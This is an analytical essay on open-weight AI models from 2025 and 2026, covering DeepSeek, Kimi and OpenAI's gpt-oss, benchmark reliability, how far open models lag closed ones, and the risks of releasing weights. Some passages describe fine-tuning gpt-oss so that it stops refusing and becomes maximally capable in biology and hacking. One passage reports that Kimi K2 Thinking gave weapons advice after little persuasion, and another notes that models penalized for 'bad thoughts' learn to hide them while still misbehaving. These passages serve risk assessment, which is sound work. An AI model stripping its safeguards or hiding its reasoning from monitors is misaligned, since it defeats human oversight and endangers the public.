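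DeepSeek v3.2 followed in December, and Mowshowitz reviewed it in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*. He thought it was slow but excellent for its price, strongest in mathematics, and the first noteworthy DeepSeek model since r1. A new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others) had made long inputs much cheaper to process. DeepSeek claimed that v3.2 performed at the level of GPT-5, and a variant called Speciale tied with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on one outside mathematics test. Running that test cost $1.07 with Speciale and $20.64 with GPT-5.

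Speed was the main practical problem. One tester measured 30 to 40 tokens a second, with average outputs of 20,000 tokens for v3.2 and 47,000 for Speciale. At that speed, an average answer takes roughly 8 to 11 minutes from v3.2 and 20 to 26 minutes from Speciale.

Mowshowitz wrote that "all signs" were that v3.2 underperformed its benchmarks, but he had asked for experiences and received almost no replies. v3.2 also scored well on several outside tests that DeepSeek had probably not targeted, and he accepted that its strength in mathematics was probably real. Teortaxes suggested that the big American labs' models are "usemaxxed", meaning trained heavily for common uses. If so, v3.2's underlying capability could be close to theirs even though it is harder to use. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but replied that he wanted his models usemaxxed because the point was to use them.

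### Kimi K2 Thinking and the two exam scores

In his July review, Mowshowitz told readers to expect a reasoning version of K2. Kimi K2 Thinking arrived in November, and he considered the delay a reason for doubt. Artificial Analysis scored it at 67, one point behind GPT-5 and ahead of every other company's models. Running the full set of tests cost $380 with K2 Thinking, $817 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between $829 and $913 with GPT-5. K2 Thinking's price per output token was a quarter of GPT-5's, but it produced more tokens than any other model tested, so the actual saving was a little over half.

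Mowshowitz found the results "suspiciously" good given how little people were talking about the model. Moonshot claimed a score of 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, while an outside source had the model in second place with 23.9%. He gave this as an example of how a company's own scores can differ from outside ones.

The two figures almost certainly measure different things. On its Kimi site, Moonshot says the model earned 44.9% with web search, a browser and code execution. GPT-5's official scores are 35.2% with tools and 24.8% without. A model with 23.9% could come second on a list of scores without tools, but not on one where GPT-5 and Grok 4 used tools. So the gap isn't evidence that Moonshot inflated its result. The company even blocked access to Hugging Face during the test because answers might have leaked there. Without the block,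 the model scored 51.3%.

Other evidence on the same page better supports his doubts. Moonshot warns that ordinary chat on its website uses fewer tools and steps, so users may not get the performance that the benchmarks measured. Mazur found that the model sometimes got stuck in loops and never answered. One user whose work involved neither mathematics nor coding found it clearly but only modestly worse than GPT-5.

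### Whether silence is good evidence

In the K2 Thinking review, Mowshowitz stated his general rule: he expects such models to perform "below their benchmark-implied weight" in practice. Much of his evidence was silence. How much that is worth depends on how likely people would have been to speak up if the model were good:

odds that it is good after silence = odds before × P(silence if good) / P(silence if mediocre)

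The same audience had talked about r1 constantly and would almost certainly have noticed another model that striking. Their silence is therefore strong evidence that neither v3.1 nor v3.2 was as striking as r1. It is much weaker evidence that the models were not useful and cheap, because people with a Claude or ChatGPT subscription might ignore such a model anyway. Suppose the chance of silence is 95% for a mediocre model and 80% for a useful one. Someone who began at even odds should then lower the probability that the model is useful only from 50% to 46%. The failed poll on v3.1 suggests that most respondents had not tried the model and so could not say whether it was disappointing.

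*Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), provides a rough check on Mowshowitz's method. Its timeline of key releases for 2025 includes r1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, and leaves out v3.1, v3.2 and K2 Thinking, the three that had met with silence. This is only one expert's list, but it suggests that the method identifies landmark releases fairly well, with Qwen as the major exception.

Private benchmarks are a better test of his rule, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind the best closed models on the nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Mowshowitz's rule predicts this larger gap on private benchmarks, but those tests may also cover harder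 or more unusual tasks, which would widen the gap even if developers had not tuned their models for public tests.

### Kimi K2.5 and K3

Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Kimi K2.5* that Moonshot built it by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2.5 could also split a task among up to 100 copies of itself. Moonshot taught it to do this by setting a time limit too short for doing the steps one after another.

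Mowshowitz's review *Kimi K2.5* is friendlier than the earlier ones. He called the model "pretty good", wrote that it had exceeded expectations and found the first reactions unusually positive. K2.5 nearly matched American models on a document-transcription task used by the podcaster Nathan Labenz, on which Chinese models had always done far worse. Eleanor Berger, a user who coded with it for a day, thought it was a bigger release than r1 and would have been content to use no other model. Another tester thought it felt a year behind.

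K2.5's scores fit his rule. It got 77% on SWE-bench against 81% for the leader, but only 46% on WeirdML, an outside test of unusual machine-learning problems, where the top three closed models got 64% to 72%. Mowshowitz found that "very telling". He also acknowledged that people who run open models often configure them wrongly, which makes the models perform much worse and makes early tests hard to trust. Some of the shortfall in practice may therefore come from the set-up and not the model.

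Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). In its announcement (Kimi, 2026), the company conceded that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also no longer especially cheap, costing as much per token as Claude Sonnet, according to Willison (2026) in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*. His usual test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, used 13,241 reasoning tokens and cost 25 cents.

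In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. He still thought its scores modestly overstated its abilities, partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort. But although he had earlier treated a good score as almost no evidence, he now wrote that benchmarks had improved and "collectively they measure real things", and that K3's scores proved it was "for real". He had also come to take Alibaba seriously, and warned that a forthcoming Qwen might well be better than K3.

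Berger went further and called K3 the first Chinese or open model that deserved its benchmark ranking. Mowshowitz replied that almost everyone else disagreed. One unpublished test supports Berger's view, a set of long office tasks on which Artificial Analysis ranked K3 second only to Fable 5.

Mowshowitz attributed many of K3's gains to its size. A reader of *On Kimi K3* on LessWrong objected that total size was the wrong measure, because K3 probably uses only about 65 billion parameters at a time, against perhaps 650 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't publish that figure, so the reader guessed it from prices. If the guess is even roughly right, Moonshot got more out of its computing power than Mowshowitz's explanation implies.

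### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model equalled or beat its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and the release of its weights. By this measure, r1 was 130 days behind at release and K3 was 95. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. It was 64 days behind at release on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

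Other groups measured particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that open models' lag behind the frontier had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Barry also tested hacking ability, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI, and the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag was 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months.

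| Measured by | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Epoch's combined index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch's combined index | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
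| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 3 months |

The choice of test changes the estimated gap about as much as Mowshowitz's discount does. Raschka's method puts K3 about three months behind, while a preliminary score on Epoch's index put it six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, the same as Mowshowitz's median guess. The disagreement is larger for r1, which Mowshowitz now thinks was about eight months behind and Raschka's method puts at a little over four. Raschka counts only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so his figures probably understate the gap between the laboratories themselves.

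Mowshowitz added that the months are "denser now", meaning that a given lag represents more progress than it used to. Epoch's averages up to May 2026 don't show this. On its index, three months corresponded to about seven points in October 2025, and four months to eight points in the first part of 2026. But these averages are rounded and predate K3, so they don't rule out a faster pace since then.

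## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the risks of releasing weights, from August 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible and tested it, which Mowshowitz had never seen Meta or DeepSeek do. He praised the test but called the release a huge mistake, mainly because he expected Chinese companies to learn OpenAI's methods from it. Measurements of the gap between open and closed models give that forecast little support. His worry that small, individually acceptable releases would add up to a large one has held up better.

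### The models and their reception

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both are mixture-of-experts reasoning models far smaller than r1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 116.8 billion parameters with 5.1 billion active, and the smaller has 20.9 billion with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI compressed most of the weights to just over four bits each, so the larger model fits on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

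The gpt-oss models reason well but have little factual knowledge. At its highest reasoning setting, the 120b model scored 92.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition without using tools, and OpenAI reported that it came close to the closed o4-mini on most tests. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 120b model scored 16.8% and the 20b model 6.7%, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz's review, quotes a user who pointed out that models of similar size from Google and Mistral score 10% to 12%. OpenAI had already argued that a model can look facts up, but Teortaxes doubted that a model with so little knowledge would recognize when it needed to.

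Users disagreed sharply about the models. One programmer found the 120b model clearly smarter than Kimi K2, r1 and Qwen 3, while another called it "atrociously bad" next to Kimi and Qwen. Others complained that it invented facts, put equations into poems or balked at discussing song lyrics. The companies hosting the model may have caused some of these problems. Havard Ihle, who runs the WeirdML test, got 35.5% from the 120b model through one set of hosts and 40.2% through another. The 20b model's score rose from 30.0% to 35.9%, so with good hosting it slightly beat the badly hosted 120b model. Mowshowitz reported these figures and wanted to check back later, but he guessed that people would find little use for either model.

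### The campaign for American open models

Mowshowitz believed OpenAI had given in to pressure. People in "high places" said America needed to lead in open models, others wanted the world to build on an "American tech stack", and critics on Twitter made OpenAI feel like the villain for keeping its weights closed. He thought everyone who had pushed for the release had made a huge mistake.

The case for release was stronger than that account suggests. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) argued that open models help poorer countries and small organizations that cannot afford closed ones, and that models made in the United States would "expand democratic AI rails". Early partners such as AI Sweden and the telecoms company Orange were looking at running the models on their own premises to keep data secure, or fine-tuning them on specialized data. In mid-2025, the main alternatives for anyone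 with such needs were Chinese models and the disappointing Llama 4.

OpenAI had found earlier that penalizing a model for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave. The company therefore did not penalize such thoughts in either gpt-oss model, so that outside safety researchers could study whether misbehaviour can be caught by reading the reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the release to do far more good than bad.

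Mowshowitz shared part of this view. He had hoped for an even smaller model that could run on an ordinary phone, because people really need open weights there and a tiny model carries less risk. For most other purposes, he thought people were better off with a cheap closed model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Testing the version an attacker would have

Mowshowitz had objected to Meta's safety results for Llama 3 because attackers would use a version without safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI dealt with that problem. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it from scratch. It then trained versions of the 120b model that no longer refused requests and were as good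 as possible at biology or hacking.

OpenAI concluded from the results that neither version reached "High" capability under its own risk framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

The trained version scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on hacking, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The results were closer on biology, and the table shows how the biology version did on the four internal tests.

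| Test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | 20% | Above | About the same |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | Below | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly above r1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three tested |

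After hostile training, gpt-oss trailed o3 on three of the four tests and led by one point on the fourth, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The comparison with open models was unequal because Wallace and colleagues did not give DeepSeek's r1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 the same training. The real lead of gpt-oss was therefore smaller than it looked, which counts in favour of OpenAI's second answer. The test also did not establish how dangerous the Chinese models could become if the same attacker trained them.

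Removing training data is one way developers might build safeguards more deeply into a model, but it did not visibly make gpt-oss safer. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The reduction was crude, and a more careful one might work better.

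### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked the AI evaluation group METR (2025), the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called most urgent. For example, it added training data on errors in laboratory protocols and wrote the new test, which uses unpublished protocols.

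OpenAI would consider only those suggestions from METR that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's main unresolved complaint was about the "High" threshold. The older o3 model had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests, so the test of published protocols seemed especially important in keeping it below High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance. It disclosed neither the numbers nor the reasoning behind them, so outsiders could check much of the testing but not OpenAI's conclusion.

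Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research guessed there was about a 25% chance that the model would, in hindsight, look as if it had met the High threshold, and about a 35% chance for o3. He also guessed that the release would cause roughly 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. But he tentatively supported it because he thought it would save more lives than it took in the long run, partly by helping safety researchers. When a commenter argued that the model was much weaker than its benchmarks, Greenblatt agreed that this was plausible, since he had looked only at test results.

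Another reviewer, David Manheim, thought OpenAI had acted as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". Mowshowitz preferred to say that OpenAI had acted as responsibly as anyone could expect in practice. He thought such testing should be mandatory for open models and wanted it for closed ones too. Steven Adler, who also praised the test, noted that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its frontier models and then quietly dropped the commitment.

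### The ratchet

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's two questions were the right rule for anyone determined to release weights, provided that a different answer would really have stopped the release. He was less sure that OpenAI had answered the second one correctly. One of its biology charts seemed to him to show "a potentially substantial jump" over existing open models. OpenAI's paper gives him some support, since even the ordinary gpt-oss model beat competing open models by a statistically significant margin on the unpublished protocols. He also pointed out that gpt-oss is much cheaper and easier to run than Kimi K2, though he didn't know whether that matters to an attacker.

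His deeper objection was that danger can build up when every lab follows the second part of the rule. Each lab can release a model only a little more dangerous than the last one, and that model becomes the baseline for the next release. In SecureBio's tests, the trained gpt-oss scored about three to five points above r1. Ten successive releases with that margin would add 30 to 50 points without any of them breaking the rule.

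The baseline for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio compared the model only with r1, because Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 had not yet come out. Once they did, OpenAI cited them as proof that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but it meant that two Chinese releases had, within weeks, made an American one easier to justify.

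Wallace and colleagues advised labs to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases would not gradually raise the risk to a high level. The first part of OpenAI's rule is meant to do this. It can work only if the threshold stays fixed, which nobody outside the company can verify, and it doesn't bind anyone else. OpenAI had already treated the closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trail by three to ten months, the range of most later estimates, they would have reached its general level of ability by about May 2026. General ability is only a rough guide to biological risk, but under its own rule, OpenAI might by then have been unable to release a model that its competitors were free to release.

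Mowshowitz conceded that if Meta and the Chinese labs will release anything regardless, one more small step by OpenAI hardly matters. A stricter rule, under which no release may be more dangerous than the last, would have to be a norm accepted by all the labs.

### The distillation forecast

Even leaving misuse aside, Mowshowitz thought the release was a mistake. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its closed models, but gpt-oss shows all of it, and other companies could train on that text or work backwards from it to OpenAI's methods. He wrote that the following chain of events would not surprise him:

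1. Chinese companies rush to distill gpt-oss, build on it and work out much of how OpenAI trained it.
2. They release a flood of new models over the next few months.
3. The gap between Chinese and American models narrows.
4. Commentators cite the new models as evidence that China is catching up and that export controls have failed.

He added that he would love to be wrong and asked readers to decide beforehand what they would conclude if it happened. He also acknowledged the best counterargument, that nobody would bother to copy models that weren't good enough. He replied that gpt-oss might be strong in exactly the areas where distillation is useful but too weak elsewhere for most people to use.

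The first step is hard to check from outside, because you can't tell from a finished model whose outputs it was trained on. There are reasons to expect a modest effect. Chinese labs already had r1's reasoning text, and their best models were roughly as capable as gpt-oss. They had the most to gain when training small models. Mowshowitz also quoted a forecast from OpenAI's o3-Pro that gpt-oss would probably bring China to "GPT-4-class performance" six to nine months sooner, but by his own account DeepSeek had plausibly matched GPT-4o the previous December.

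New Chinese models followed gpt-oss, but their timing is weak evidence that it influenced them. DeepSeek v3.1 appeared the same month, probably too soon to owe much to gpt-oss, and Mowshowitz had told readers before the gpt-oss release to expect a reasoning version of Kimi K2.

The third step is the easiest to test, and the evidence was against it at first. In its December paper on v3.2, DeepSeek wrote that open models had been falling further behind closed ones since r1. Epoch AI's index also showed no narrowing between October 2025 and May 2026. The gap looked smaller by some measures late in 2026, but by then Moonshot was training far larger models of its own. As for the fourth step, people had been citing Chinese models since DeepSeek v3, more than seven months before gpt-oss, as proof that export controls had failed. Distillation could still have had a smaller effect, since these figures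 don't show how quickly Chinese labs would have advanced without OpenAI's help.

### Safety testing at DeepSeek and Moonshot

Mowshowitz found no mention of safety testing in DeepSeek's v3.2 paper, or any explanation of why the company thought it unnecessary. He called this "deeply irresponsible and completely unacceptable". A month earlier, in his review of Kimi K2 Thinking, he had quoted a report from Manheim that the model would give dangerous weapons advice after very little persuasion. Two of the three replies to that report treated it as good news.

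Both observations have limits, because a company can test a model without publishing the results, and Manheim's report is one person's experience. By Mowshowitz's own argument, refusals also matter little in an open model, so the more serious problem is that neither review could cite a developer's test of what its model could do after hostile training. OpenAI published such a test, which let even its critics debate the numbers.

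Outsiders have partly filled the gap, but only after release. Lawfare described an independent evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting new flaws. Moonshot released K2.5 within about two months of both American models.

### Hacking with open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that capable open models would probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence. In July, Axios (2026) reported in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that open models were approaching the hacking ability of closed ones, which gave criminals an option that no company monitors. But on 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen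 a comparable rise in attacks.

Soon afterwards, on 24 November, the NCSC announced a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking software, originally written for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to models that run on a company's servers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

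This is the best evidence so far that criminals use open models at scale, but the agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. It also did not name any AI model. Some of those using open models would presumably have turned to resellers if they had to, but a company can find and close a reseller's accounts, while it cannot recall an open model.

The harm was also more ordinary than Mowshowitz's worst cases. The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, expected AI to favour attackers at least in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised. His judgement counts against Zuckerberg's claim that wide access helps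 defenders more, though Chismon was writing about AI in general and not only about open weights.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks resembling the steps for making a virus, using harmless materials. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

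So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were also computer-based, so they may have overstated how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

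The trial included no open models, but it did include o3, which OpenAI had found slightly better at biology than the trained gpt-oss. If o3 and its rivals gave novices little help, gpt-oss probably would not have given them much more. A rough calculation shows how far this should move Greenblatt's 35% for o3. Suppose that "High" means at least doubling a novice's odds of success. By the researchers' own estimate, a trial with so few successes would miss such an effect 64% of the time, and it would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if there were no effect:

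0.35 × 0.64 / (0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.95) ≈ 27%

His 25% for gpt-oss should fall too, but not by much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because nobody had trained the models specially for the work and many participants used them poorly. The trial also ended in August 2025, and given the usual lag, the best open models had passed the ones it tested by the end of the following summer.
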